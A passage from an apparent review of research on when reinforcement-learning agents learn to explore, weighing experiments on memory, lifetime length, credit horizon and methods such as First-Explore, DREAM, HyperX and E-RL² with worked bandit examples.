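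METTA's training had no bonus for novelty, information or random behaviour, so in that sense its exploration came from reward. It also chose its actions without randomness in the tests, so it was not finding new squares by chance. The only machinery it adds is a memory with two parts, step-by-step updates and summaries of past episodes. When Najar and colleagues switched off the updates, success in new mazes fell sharply. Without the summaries, success stayed near zero for about the first 500,000 steps of training.

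This is good evidence that an agent may fail to explore because it cannot remember enough, even when exploring would earn it more reward. But METTA also gave up no reward by searching, because the maze gives reward only at the goal.

Najar and colleagues also tested METTA on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. It succeeded more than half the time on kinds of task it had not seen in training, well ahead of RL². But the agent could see the goal's position and mainly had to work out what kind of task it faced. In a separate pushing task with a hidden goal, METTA succeeded much more often in its first episode with the step-by-step memory updates than without them. The version without updates was still behind after 25 episodes, so remembering past attempts did not make up for learning too little during each one.

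## Which conditions exploration depends on

When Najar and colleagues switched off part of METTA's memory, the agent did much worse in new mazes, although the tasks and the reward stayed the same. Researchers can test the other conditions the same way, by changing one and keeping the rest fixed. Such tests can help show whether an agent explores at all without that condition and, separately, how well it explores.

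### How much tasks must differ, and for how long

In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) asked when an agent should adapt to its task and when it should follow a fixed habit. They used a two-armed bandit in which one arm always gives a reward of 0 and the other gives an average reward of μ. Each lifetime has a new μ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σₚ. Individual rewards from that arm vary around μ with standard deviation σₗ. So σₚ measures how much the tasks differ, and σₗ determines how many pulls the agent needs to find out which task it has.

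The agent pulls the uncertain arm n times and forms an estimate μ̂ of its average payoff. For the remaining T − n pulls, it takes that arm only if the estimate is above 0. Its expected total reward is

−n + (T − n) E[μ · P(μ̂ > 0)]

The first term is the price of exploring, since each exploratory pull loses 1 on average. The second is what the agent earns afterwards.

If payoffs have no noise, one pull reveals μ. In that case, with σₚ = 1, the uncertain arm is better in 16 percent of lifetimes, and knowing μ adds an average of 0.083 to the payoff of each remaining pull, so exploring is worthwhile only if the lifetime has at least 14 pulls. With σₚ = 0.5, the uncertain arm is better in only 2 percent of lifetimes, and the minimum rises to 237 pulls. Noise also raises the minimum. With σₚ = 1 and σₗ = 3, no amount of exploring increases the expected total payoff over 100 pulls, while over 1,000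 pulls the best plan uses about 20 to explore.

A fixed habit can therefore be best either because the tasks differ too little or because the agent has too little time to learn the difference and use it. In the second case, adapting would help a great deal if the agent could do it faster. The formula somewhat understates the value of exploring because it makes the agent choose n in advance. A policy that could stop after one terrible payoff would sometimes benefit from trying the arm when a policy with a fixed n would not.

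Lange and Sprekeler then used the RL² method to train recurrent networks on many combinations of σₚ and σₗ. To measure exploration, they tested the networks on bandits whose uncertain arm always had a mean reward of −1, and counted how often each network pulled it. The results matched the theory. Some combinations produced networks that explored and then settled on one arm. Others produced networks that always took the safe arm, even in lifetimes where the other arm was better. The boundary between the two moved as lifetimes got longer.

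Near the boundary between tasks that favor exploring and tasks that don't, whether a network learned to explore depended on its random starting conditions. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks, differing only in those conditions, on a task where exploring was slightly better. Some networks never pulled the uncertain arm, while the rest explored by widely varying amounts. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 adopted a similar strategy.

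Lifetime length had the same kind of effect in a six-by-six grid with three hidden rewards. The small reward was in the same square in every lifetime, the medium one could be in any of 5 squares, and the large one could be in any of 11. An agent that reached a reward collected it, went back to the start, and could collect it again. Agents trained on short lifetimes walked to the small reward over and over. Those trained on longer lifetimes first searched for the medium reward, and those trained on the longest searched for the large one. Near the end of a lifetime, agents that no longer had time to reach a distant reward switched to the small one.

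The small reward was always available, so an agent that searched for a better one gave up immediate reward. It is unclear whether AdA ever had to make that trade-off. The grid agents also did worse when Lange and Sprekeler tested them on lifetimes shorter or longer than the one they had trained on.

A long lifetime does not make exploration worthwhile if what the agent learns soon goes out of date. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) gives the example of a player who earns a dollar for each head and chooses between two coins. The first lands heads 99 percent of the time. The second is equally likely to be a coin that always lands heads or one that always lands tails, but before each new toss there is a 99 percent chance that it is replaced by another coin drawn the same way. Even if the second coin has just landed heads, the chance that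 it does so again is only 50.5 percent. The best policy always chooses the first coin and earns 99 cents per toss on average, while Thompson sampling keeps trying the second and earns at most 75 cents.

*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) argues that exploring is useful only because an agent meets similar situations again and is uncertain about them. The paper builds retries into the training objective by scoring a policy on the best of several tries. Suppose only one of two arms pays, and it is arm B with probability 0.75 and arm A otherwise. With one try, the best policy always picks B. If the better of two tries counts, the best policy picks A a quarter of the time. This objective rewards variety directly, whereas ordinary reward can produce exploration only if the task itself includes a second chance.

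### Changing one condition at a time

Rentschler and Roberts varied the length of lifetimes, the agent's memory and its credit horizon in one set of experiments. Their agent is Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained language model with about three billion parameters, plus a small set of trainable weights. They trained it by deep Q-learning, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table. The network takes the recent history of actions, observations and rewards as input and outputs a value for each possible action. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value.

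One task was a three-armed bandit with payoffs of 0 or 1. The other was Frozen Lake, a small grid in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Three numbers set the conditions:

- **n** is the average number of episodes in a lifetime. After every episode, the task changes with probability 1/n.
- **X** is the number of tokens, or small pieces of text, that the network can read back over.
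- **γ_episode** is the discount that training applies between one episode and the next. Developers who train language-model agents across repeated attempts face the same choice.

In the main setting, n was 30, X was 1,024 and γ_episode was 0.9. Rentschler and Roberts rescaled all scores so that random play gets 0 and an oracle gets 1. The next table shows the results for shorter lifetimes.

| Average lifetime n | Epsilon-greedy, bandit | Thompson sampling, bandit | Trained agent, bandit | Trained agent, gridworld |
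|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears when tasks don't recur. That is correct as theory, but these scores are weak evidence for it. At n = 1, each bandit lasts one pull, which the agent makes knowing nothing about the arms. No policy can beat chance, so a bandit score near 0 was certain in advance. The decline from 30 to 3 doesn't show a loss of exploration either. Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy explore by design, and their scores fell too, because a short lifetime leaves any agent less time to use what it has learned.

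The lack of a greedy baseline matters here too. If the arms' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, random play earns 0.5 per pull and the oracle earns 0.75. A greedy policy would earn 0.5 on its first pull, 0.583 on its second and 0.625 on its third, which is halfway from random play to the oracle. At n = 3, it would score a little over 0.3, about the same as the trained agent. The trained agent may therefore beat Thompson sampling in short lifetimes because it explores less than Thompson sampling does.

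### Memory

Shortening the agent's memory had a sharper effect:

| Memory X (tokens) | Bandit | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 | −0.052 | not reported |

The bandit agent still did better than chance as its memory length, X, was shortened, until X reached 32. The gridworld agent had already lost most of its score at 256. Rentschler and Roberts attribute the difference to the gridworld's longer episodes, which take up more of the memory. The bandit agent scored highest at 256, so more memory was not always better, though the margins of error for 256 and 1,024 overlap.

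These results establish that the agent needs memory to adapt, but not that it needs memory to explore. An agent that cannot remember its payoffs cannot exploit them, so a chance-level score could come from an agent that had stopped exploring or from one that still explored but forgot the results. The calculation in the two-arm example is a stronger reason to call memory a condition for exploration, because a policy without memory earns most there by never trying the unknown arm.

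The type of network also matters. Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, built a T-shaped maze to test memory alone. The agent sees at the start which of two places holds the goal, walks down a long corridor, and must then turn toward the goal. Transformers trained by deep Q-learning solved mazes in which they had to remember the goal's location for 1,500 steps. Ordinary recurrent networks began to fail at 250 steps and did worse than an agent that guesses at the junction. Both had the whole history as input, so access to the past does not guarantee that a network learns to use it.

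### Whether a long credit horizon is necessary

When Rentschler and Roberts set γ_episode to 0, so that training counted only the reward of the current episode, the agent's score in the gridworld fell from 0.670 to 0.408, but they found no appreciable loss of reward on the three-armed bandit. The agent's choices on the bandit still varied between runs at first and became more consistent later. Rentschler and Roberts had expected exploration to disappear. A bandit episode is one pull, so the network learns to predict each arm's immediate payoff, and the agent takes the arm with the highest prediction. In the two-arm example, such an agent would never try the unknown arm.

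They explain the bandit result by an effect that they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. The account has four steps:

1. With γ_episode at 0, the network's value for an arm is an estimate of that arm's next payoff.
2. If the network instead gave a random draw from the payoffs that it treats as likely, choosing the highest draw would amount to Thompson sampling.
3. Networks normally estimate the average payoff, which would rule this out. But a transformer's output can vary in an apparently random way with the details of a long, messy history.
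4. Each pull changes the history, so the estimates shift as if the network were drawing samples, and an arm that doesn't have the best record sometimes comes out on top.

Earlier researchers got agents to explore without a bonus by deliberately randomising their value estimates. Rentschler and Roberts propose that the transformer supplies this randomness by itself, but acknowledge that they have no theory to establish it.

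The second step conflates uncertainty about an arm's average payoff with randomness in the payoffs themselves. Thompson sampling draws from the agent's beliefs about the average. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows how much the difference matters. Suppose the agent knows that arm 1 pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and that arm 2 always pays 0.9. Thompson sampling always takes arm 2, because the agent knows both averages. An agent that draws from the possible payoffs instead gets a 1 for arm 1 half the time and takes that arm. Each time it does, it loses 0.4 on average compared with taking arm 2, so its average loss is 0.2 per pull for as long as it plays.

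The agent that Rentschler and Roberts trained did settle down as it gained experience, so it was probably not drawing from the payoffs. To act like Thompson sampling, its estimates would have to vary in line with its uncertainty about the averages, and the training gives no reason to expect that. Deep Q-learning minimises the squared difference between estimate and target. If an estimate equals the true average plus an unrelated error e, the expected squared difference is

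Var(r) + E[e²]

Training reduces variation in the estimates wherever it can. Any sampling that comes from the variation that remains is a by-product of imperfect training, so a better-trained network should do less of it.

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, used supervised learning to train a transformer to predict the best action from a history of play. Its training error is lowest when the probability it gives each arm equals the chance that the arm is best, given the history. An agent that picks arms with those probabilities is doing Thompson sampling, and the trained network did explore without being trained to. This training doesn't have to trace later rewards back to earlier actions, so exploration in general does not require a long credit horizon. But someone has to supply the best action for every training task,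 so the method doesn't learn from reward alone.

Chen and colleagues found that even with that training, transformers of this kind broke the rules that a true posterior sampler must follow, and they still did so when forced to ignore the order of past pulls. Transformers evidently often produce irregular outputs, but irregularity alone does not make those outputs good posterior samples.

### A simpler explanation for the bandit result

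A greedy policy accounts for most of the bandit result without any sampling, because it tries one arm after another until one gives a reward. The greedy policy that Duan and colleagues tested on five-armed bandits with 100 pulls would score about 0.74 on the scale used here. That task has more arms and longer lifetimes, but an agent does not need to value information to score near 0.7 on three arms.

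The changing choices aren't conclusive, because each run began with different random play in memory. Rentschler and Roberts don't say whether this random play came from the task being tested. If it did, the agent had information about the arms before making any choices. If it came from other tasks, it gave the agent no useful information but could still have shifted the first few estimates.

The training data also came from uniformly random actions, so the network saw the results of every arm, including any its own policy would have stopped pulling. This makes learning in the outer loop much easier than when an agent trains on its own choices. But random play spreads pulls evenly over the arms, while a trained agent concentrates on one, so during testing the network soon receives histories unlike those it trained on. This mismatch may cause some of the variation in its estimates.

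Greedy play eventually fails on many bandits, because unlucky early pulls can leave the agent stuck on a worse arm. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows that greedy play succeeds in the long run, whatever its starting data, if learning a worse arm's average payoff is always enough to show that the arm is not the best.

Suppose an agent knows that one arm gives a reward 90 percent of the time and the rest do so 10 percent of the time. If it keeps pulling a bad arm, it will learn that the arm is bad and switch. If the arms can have any success rates, an arm that rewards it 60 percent of the time might be the best one, and the agent can stay with it for good. A greedy agent's regret then keeps growing in proportion to the number of pulls. Slivkins and colleagues show that this happens with positive probability, which may be very small, so it can go unnoticed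 when the average lifetime is 30 pulls.

Greedy play also does better when there are many good arms. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) proves that, for some distributions of payoffs, the regret of one greedy method grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of pulls if there are enough arms. So when an agent with a short credit horizon does well in a bandit experiment, we need a greedy baseline to know whether the agent still explores or the task required little exploration.

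A better test would use the two-arm example, where the unknown arm looks worse than the known one, so an accurate greedy agent would not try it. An agent doing Thompson sampling would be just as likely to try the unknown arm if it had only one pull in its lifetime as it would be on the first of many. An agent that had learned the value of information would try it only if more pulls followed.

### What the gridworld adds

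The gridworld result is better evidence that the credit horizon matters, because the margins of error around the two scores (0.408 ± 0.089 and 0.670 ± 0.074) do not overlap. Rewards within the episode can explain the agent's remaining success at γ_episode = 0. These rewards still counted, with their own discount, and the agent earned nothing until it reached the goal, so it had an incentive to search even when later episodes did not count. Counting later episodes adds an incentive to test unfamiliar routes, because a shorter path earns more every time the agent uses it.

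An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, fits this reading. They trained a larger Llama model on Frozen Lake and valued the last action of each episode only by its own reward, ignoring rewards from later episodes. The agent performed poorly when left to explore by itself, so they had to begin each test with 20 episodes in which random actions gradually gave way to the agent's own choices. The two papers also differ in model, training data and reward, so the credit horizon may not explain the whole difference.

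Reward alone also can't show whether a longer horizon helped the gridworld agent find better routes or make better use of routes it had already found. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* argues that returns are not a fair measure of exploration for this reason, and divides the missing reward into the parts due to poor exploration and poor exploitation. Rentschler and Roberts did not separate the two.

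The conclusions about recurring tasks and memory still hold, mainly because theory supports them. Exploration depends on both in the sense that an agent lacking either has nothing to gain from information. A long credit horizon is necessary only when untried options look worse than familiar ones, because an agent trained on reward alone then has no reason to try them unless training counts the later benefit. If untried options look at least as good, an agent can gather information while pursuing only immediate reward, though a longer horizon still affects how well it explores.

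Exploration can require a long horizon. In Lange and Sprekeler's bandit with σₚ = 1, no noise and an endless lifetime, pulling the uncertain arm is worthwhile only if the discount factor is above 0.92. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Rentschler and Roberts used in their main experiments, never exploring would be the optimal policy in this bandit.

Even when the objective counts later reward, an agent won't learn to explore if training fails to connect that reward with the action that made it possible. Ni and colleagues tested this with a second version of their T-shaped maze, where the sign showing the goal's position is one step behind the start. The agent has to step back to read the sign before walking to the junction. This detour has no penalty and raises the expected final reward, which is undiscounted, from 0.5 to 1.

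Transformers did better than recurrent networks when the reward came about 100 steps after the detour, and extra layers helped up to roughly that distance. At 250 steps, agents with either kind of network failed because they had not learned to take the one step back. Memory and the walk itself were not the obstacles, since the transformers had already remembered a sign for 1,500 steps in the other version and the agents were reaching the junction.

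## Why training can settle on never exploring

In the longest T-shaped mazes, agents failed to learn a detour that carried no penalty and would have doubled their expected reward. So the argument's fifth premise, that training finds a policy close to the best one, can fail even when the first four hold. The problem gets worse when exploring means giving up reward, because training can push the agent away from exploring before the agent has learned to benefit from it.

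### Where the variety comes from during training

The outer loop can only strengthen behaviour that occurs, so something has to make the agent try different actions before it has learned to explore.

In policy-gradient training, the network gives each action a probability, and the trainer draws an action according to those probabilities. A new network usually gives every arm a similar probability, so it tries them all. As training goes on, some probabilities approach 0 and the variety shrinks. An entropy bonus delays this. Take a single choice between a known arm that pays 0.5 and an unknown arm that pays 0.45 on average, and suppose training maximises reward plus β times entropy (measured with natural logarithms). The best policy takes the unknown arm with probability

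1 / (1 + e^(0.05/β))

This is 0.49 at β = 1, 0.27 at β = 0.05 and less than 0.01 at β = 0.01. In their bandit experiments, Wang and colleagues lowered the weight from 1.0 to 0, so by the end of training the bonus gave the agent no reason to take an arm that looked worse. They kept a small fixed weight in their other tasks, 0.05 in the two-room task and 0.001 in the photograph task.

An entropy bonus does not depend on what an action might reveal. Nishimori and colleagues compare an arm that always pays 2 with a second arm that pays 1 on average. In one case the second arm always pays 1, and in the other it is equally likely to be any of ten arms, one of which pays 10 and the rest nothing. Under an entropy bonus, the best policy chooses the second arm equally often in both cases, although only in the second case could the agent find an arm that pays more than 2.

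The agent that Wang and colleagues trained on an 11-armed bandit learned when and how to explore from reward, although a person had to choose how much randomness to add and how quickly to remove it. Random choice explains why the agent pulled the informative arm at all. It doesn't explain why the trained agent pulled that arm on its first turn and never again, or why it then went to the arm that the payoff indicated. The agent learned that pattern from reward, and the bonus that might have favoured other patterns was gone by the end of training.

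An agent that trains on its own choices can stop collecting information partway through training, unlike the one that Rentschler and Roberts trained on random play.

### Exploring without random actions

Training does not always need added randomness. In *Depth and nonlinearity induce implicit exploration for RL*, Dauparas, Tomioka and Hofmann (2018) trained deep Q-learning agents that always took the action with the highest estimated value. These agents learned mountain car, in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to gain speed, as well as, or slightly better than, agents that started with random actions and phased them out. Results were similar for two other standard tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-jointed arm.

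Whether the agent learned mountain car depended on its type of network. An agent whose estimates were a linear function of its inputs never reached the goal, but one with a single hidden layer of 128 units learned the task.

Dauparas and colleagues suggest that the greedy agents explored because their initial estimates were too high. In mountain car, every step brings a penalty until the car reaches the goal. A new network's estimates start near zero, so anything the agent has not tried looks better than what it has tried. A flexible network can lower its estimates for the places the agent has visited and leave the rest high, while a linear network tends to lower them all together.

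Subtracting a constant from every reward can change whether a greedy agent gets stuck on the worse arm. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, another always gives 0.9, and the agent's estimates start at 0. If the agent pulls the first arm first, its estimate for that arm rises above 0 and it never tries the other. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes them to −0.5 and −0.1, which leaves the second arm better. Now when the agent pulls the first arm, its estimate for that arm falls below 0, so it tries the second arm and stays with it.

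Optimism cannot be the whole explanation, because the pole-balancing task has positive rewards and the greedy agents learned it too. The finding also concerns only exploration during training on a single task. The agent tries new actions because its weights keep changing, so this exploration ends when the weights are frozen. It can help the outer loop find a good policy, but it is not a policy that explores each new task.

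### How an untrained agent can lose by exploring

The earlier calculation for the two-arm example assumed that after one pull of the unknown arm, which is equally likely to pay 0.9 or 0, the agent takes the better arm every time. A new network cannot do this. Suppose that after trying the unknown arm it picks the better arm with probability q on each later pull. If the unknown arm is good, those pulls average 0.9q + 0.5(1 − q). If it is bad, they average 0.5q. The overall average is

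0.25 + 0.45q

This is more than the known arm's 0.5 only if q is above about 0.56. An agent that chooses at random has q = 0.5 and averages 0.475, so exploring makes it worse off than always taking the known arm. A longer lifetime increases the total loss, from 0.275 over ten pulls to 2.5 over a hundred.

| Probability q of picking the better arm | Shortest lifetime in which exploring is worthwhile |
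|---|---|
| 0.50 | never |
| 0.56 | 27 pulls |
| 0.60 | 4 pulls |
| 1.00 | 2 pulls |

A small improvement in q therefore makes a big difference, but q improves only if the agent keeps pulling the unknown arm. Training changes both q and how often the agent pulls that arm, and the outcome depends on which changes faster. Early on, the network hardly distinguishes between histories, so it tends to learn that the unknown arm pays 0.05 less on average. As it learns this, it pulls the arm less often and gets fewer examples of what to do after the arm has paid 0.9. If q passes 0.56 soon enough, training starts to favour exploring. Otherwise the agent stops trying the arm, and q stops improving.

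In this small example, the agent may well learn to explore eventually. If the unknown arm gives 0.9 on the first pull, pulling it again yields 0.4 more than the known arm. If it gives 0, pulling it again yields 0.5 less. Both differences are much larger than the expected loss of 0.05 that discourages the first pull.

The same arithmetic helps explain why the agent that Wang and colleagues trained learned to give up reward for information. Suppose that after pulling the informative arm, the agent picks the target with probability q and one of the other ordinary arms otherwise. Over five pulls it earns 4.55 + 16q on average, ignoring discounting, while random choices among the ordinary arms earn 7. Exploring is better once q exceeds 0.15, and guessing already gives a q of 0.1. But the order in which an agent learns things can decide whether it explores at all. If this agent had first learned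 to search the ordinary arms greedily, which earns 11, q would have had to reach 0.40 before the informative arm was worth pulling.

### Agents that learned to stop

Norman and Clune identify two properties that together can lead training to settle on never exploring. First, the best policy gives up immediate reward to explore. Second, exploring raises total reward only if the agent is then reliable enough at using what it found.

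Their bandit has both properties. It has one arm that always gives a reward of 0.5 and nine whose mean rewards are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the best of the nine gives about 1.5 on average. Suppose an agent has tried all nine and then picks the best with probability q, and otherwise picks at random from the other nine arms, including the fixed one. Even ignoring the reward it lost while trying them, it does better than the fixed arm only if q is above about 0.38, and choosing among all ten arms at random gives a q of 0.1. This threshold is much higher than in the bandit with the informative arm.

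Norman and Clune also tested agents in Dark Treasure Rooms, the grid of hidden rewards between −4 and 2, and in Ray Maze. In Ray Maze, the agent measures distances to the walls along 15 lines of sight and can see three objects. Each object has a 30 percent chance of giving a reward of 1 and otherwise gives a penalty of 1. Only the first object the agent touches in an episode counts, and a lifetime has four episodes. Touching an unknown object loses 0.4 on average, but if the object is good, the agent can return to it in each later episode. With n episodes left afterwards, the expected gain is −0.4 + 0.3n. So the agent should touch an object in the first episode, and another in the second if the first was bad, for an average total of at most 0.64.

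The table shows average total reward over a lifetime. "Never exploring" means always pulling the fixed arm in the bandit and touching nothing in the other two tasks.

| Task | Random actions | Never exploring | RL² | First-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, 100 pulls | 5.2 | 50 | 56.1 | 127.7 |
| Dark Treasure Rooms, 10 episodes | −5.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Ray Maze, 4 episodes | −0.23 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |

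In all three tasks, an agent that starts out acting at random can improve its score if it stops exploring. RL² mostly did this. Four of its five bandit runs stayed on the fixed arm, and the fifth earned about 80. In Ray Maze, the RL² agents turned on the spot. VariBAD, a related method that trains a separate network to form a belief about the task, did no better, scoring 0.2 in Dark Treasure Rooms and 0 in Ray Maze. First-Explore, Norman and Clune's own method, earned slightly more on the bandit than Thompson sampling, which earned 123.3.

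The comparison between First-Explore and RL² doesn't isolate a single difference, because First-Explore also uses another training procedure. First-Explore outscored RL² by 128.4 to 117.9 even when the fixed arm paid 0 and exploring lost nothing. Comparing RL²'s own results across payoffs gives cleaner evidence. When Norman and Clune raised the fixed arm's payoff from 0 to 0.5, any given policy would earn at least as much as before, yet RL²'s score fell from 117.9 to 56.1.

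Norman and Clune also made Dark Treasure Rooms easier by reducing the penalties. An agent then needed more than one return visit, instead of more than three, to make trying a new square worthwhile. RL² still earned only 0.4, compared with 4.4 for First-Explore. Longer training did not help either. RL² and VariBAD learned to stand still almost immediately, and they had stopped improving by the end of their runs.

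### Training one policy to explore and another to exploit

First-Explore removes the immediate loss from exploring by training two policies. They share a network except for its last layer. In each new task, training goes through these steps:

1. The explore policy plays an episode, which goes into a shared record.
2. The exploit policy reads the record and plays one episode of its own, which does not go into the record.
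3. If the exploit policy's return equals or beats its best so far in this task, its episode becomes an example for training the exploit policy.
4. If the return is strictly better than the previous best, the explore policy's latest episode also becomes an example for training the explore policy.
5. The two policies repeat this until the lifetime ends.

A copy of the network learns to imitate the chosen episodes and replaces the original from time to time. The explore policy's own reward has no effect on its training, so it can pull a bad arm any number of times, provided that the exploit policy sometimes does better afterwards. The exploit policy does not have to be reliable at first, because training imitates the episodes in which it succeeded.

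Neither the exploring policy nor the exploiting policy earns a high total reward alone, so Norman and Clune combine them after training. The agent explores for the first k episodes and exploits for the rest. They test every possible k on new tasks and choose the one with the highest average total reward. In Dark Treasure Rooms, the chosen agent explores for two episodes and earns a total of 2.0. A policy that explored perfectly for one episode and only exploited afterwards could earn at most 1.78.

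The method may explore in a poor order because its explore policy learns only to improve the next exploit episode. Norman and Clune give the example of someone who has four days to survey a plain and starts from its centre every morning. Walking in a spiral covers the most new ground on the first day, but the surveyor then has to cross that ground again on the other three. Surveying one quarter each day covers as much on the first day and avoids the repeated crossing. The agent also switches from exploring to exploiting after a fixed number of episodes, even if it finds an excellent option in the first. Penalties do not restrain the explore policy, so a robot trained this way might try dangerous things in a real kitchen.

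### Learning to explore and to use the results

The trap is worse when exploring means giving up reward, but an agent can get stuck even when it doesn't. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. A robot chef has no reason to look for the ingredients until it can cook with them, but it can't learn to cook until it can find them.

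A lifetime of two choices demonstrates the problem. One action on the first choice reveals the task, and the others reveal nothing. On the second choice, one action gives a reward of 1, and which one depends on the task. No action on the first choice earns or loses reward. But Q-learning values each first action by how well the agent does afterwards, and early in training the agent cannot yet use the revealed information. The revealing action therefore gets a low value, and the agent rarely takes it again.

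This can be slow. Suppose an agent has eight actions, faces one of eight tasks in each lifetime, and acts at random 10 percent of the time. Once it has stopped preferring the revealing action, it takes that action about once in 80 lifetimes. Each task comes up in an eighth of those lifetimes, so the agent practises its response to a given task about once in 640 lifetimes. Meanwhile, it gets plenty of practice at guessing. It will eventually learn the better policy, but the delay grows quickly with the number of actions, tasks and exploratory steps.

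Liu and colleagues' method, DREAM, lets the agent learn to use information before it has learned to find it. During training, each task has a label, such as the number of the kitchen. The exploit policy learns to act well using a compressed version of the label, which leaves out details that don't affect reward, such as the colour of the walls. The explore policy then earns reward for gathering observations from which another network can reconstruct the compressed label. New tasks have no label, so the exploit policy uses the reconstruction instead.

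In one test, the agent had to walk round a barrier in a simulated room to read a sign that named the colour of the object to collect. Collecting the wrong object brought a penalty of 1. DREAM was the only method that learned to read the sign. The agents that learned exploring and exploiting together avoided all the objects and earned about zero reward. Liu and colleagues trained each method only three times, but they found the same pattern in two other settings, a grid with buses to unknown destinations and a kitchen with unmarked fridges.

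DREAM shows that the failure is not due to a lack of capacity to explore. But its explore policy is rewarded according to a measure of information, and someone has to supply the labels, so the result does not show that reward alone can teach exploration.

### When reward is rare

An agent can also fail because random behaviour almost never leads to a reward. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a simulated running robot that has to go forwards in half of all lifetimes and backwards in the others. The robot earns reward for speed in the right direction, but only once it is more than 5 units from the start. The best plan is to run just over 5 units one way and turn round if there is no reward. RL² and five other methods all learned nothing useful and scored slightly below 0.

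Zintgraf and colleagues then gave an agent the correct belief about its task at every step, so that it did not have to learn how to interpret its observations. It still scored −3. When they added a training bonus for new combinations of position and belief, it scored 824. The agent already had what it needed to recognise the task, so the problem was a lack of varied experience for the outer loop.

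The HyperX method learns the belief as well. It adds the same novelty bonus and a second bonus for visiting places where the network's predictions about the task are still poor. Both bonuses shrink to zero during training. HyperX scored 820 on the running task.

A bonus that rewards only new positions helps less than one that also depends on the agent's belief. An agent that has run too far in the wrong direction has to go back through positions it has already visited, where a bonus for new positions gives it little reward. If the bonus also depends on the belief, those positions count as new once the agent knows that it should be going the other way. With the correct belief supplied, the bonus for positions alone gave a score of 639.

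Training can also settle on a poor way of exploring. In another of Zintgraf and colleagues' tasks, a treasure lies somewhere on a circle around a mountain. The agent can walk around the circle until it finds the treasure, or climb the mountain to see where the treasure is and then go straight to it. Climbing brings a larger penalty per step but gives a higher total reward. RL² and VariBAD learned only to walk around the circle, while HyperX learned to climb in all ten training runs.

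This makes HyperX's failure in Norman and Clune's tasks look puzzling, since climbing the mountain also means giving up immediate reward. HyperX scored −0.2 in Dark Treasure Rooms and 0.07 in Ray Maze. Norman and Clune point out that the task's reward keeps discouraging exploration while the bonus fades, so a fading bonus should work if the agent learns to use the information before the bonus is gone. That should be easier on the mountain, where one look shows the treasure's exact position, than in the treasure rooms, where the agent has to remember several squares and revisit the good ones while avoiding the bad. Norman and Clune also ran HyperX for ten times as long, with the bonus fading ten times more slowly, but the agent still ended up staying mostly where it was.

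### Leaving out the reward from exploratory episodes

A simpler remedy is to stop counting the reward that the agent earns while exploring. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a version of RL² called E-RL². They label the first few episodes of each lifetime as exploratory. The agent still sees the rewards from those episodes, but the trainer uses the return

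G = Σ γᵗ χₜ rₜ

where χₜ is 0 during exploratory episodes and 1 afterwards. An exploratory action can now gain credit only through later reward.

One test of E-RL² used Krazy World, a grid where the agent has to find out which colours mean goals, deadly squares, ice or locked doors, and sometimes what its own controls do. RL² consistently found one goal and then stopped exploring. E-RL² had the best final score of the four methods compared, although its results varied a lot early in training. In mazes of 20 by 20 squares, RL² found the goal only occasionally, while E-RL² solved many of them.

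*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that ignoring these rewards leaves the agent with fewer to learn from. It is also hard to tell which exploratory action deserves credit for a later success. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this problem in E-MAML, a related method from the same paper by Stadie and colleagues. E-MAML stores what it learns in its weights.

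A more basic limit is that the agent may not learn to explore even if the first pull's reward does not count. In the two-arm example, this removes the 0.05 loss from trying the unknown arm. But later pulls still average 0.25 + 0.45q, so exploring is worse than always taking the known arm unless q is above 0.56. And if the agent has learned to take the known arm whatever it saw first, the return is the same whichever arm it pulls first, so training does not reinforce exploring. This fits Liu and colleagues' test of E-RL² in the grid with buses, where it earned no more than an agent that does not explore, although rewards in its exploratory episode did not count.

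The writer Gwern makes a similar proposal in the essay *Free-Play Periods for RL Agents*. One of its examples is Dactyl, a robot hand that learned in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube. Dactyl starts with the cube in its hand, and dropping it ends the attempt with a penalty. Shaking and stretching for a few seconds might teach Dactyl a lot about the particular hand it controls, but would probably make it drop the cube. Similarly, a robot footballer that practises kicking at the start of a match falls behind. Gwern argues that such agents learn to be cautious from the first step and pick up only the information they happen to come across.

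The proposed solution, free play, is to set all rewards to zero for a fixed number of steps at the start of an episode, then continue as normal. Gwern knew of nobody who had tried this, but E-RL² is very similar, except that it ignores the rewards from whole episodes rather than just the first steps of one.

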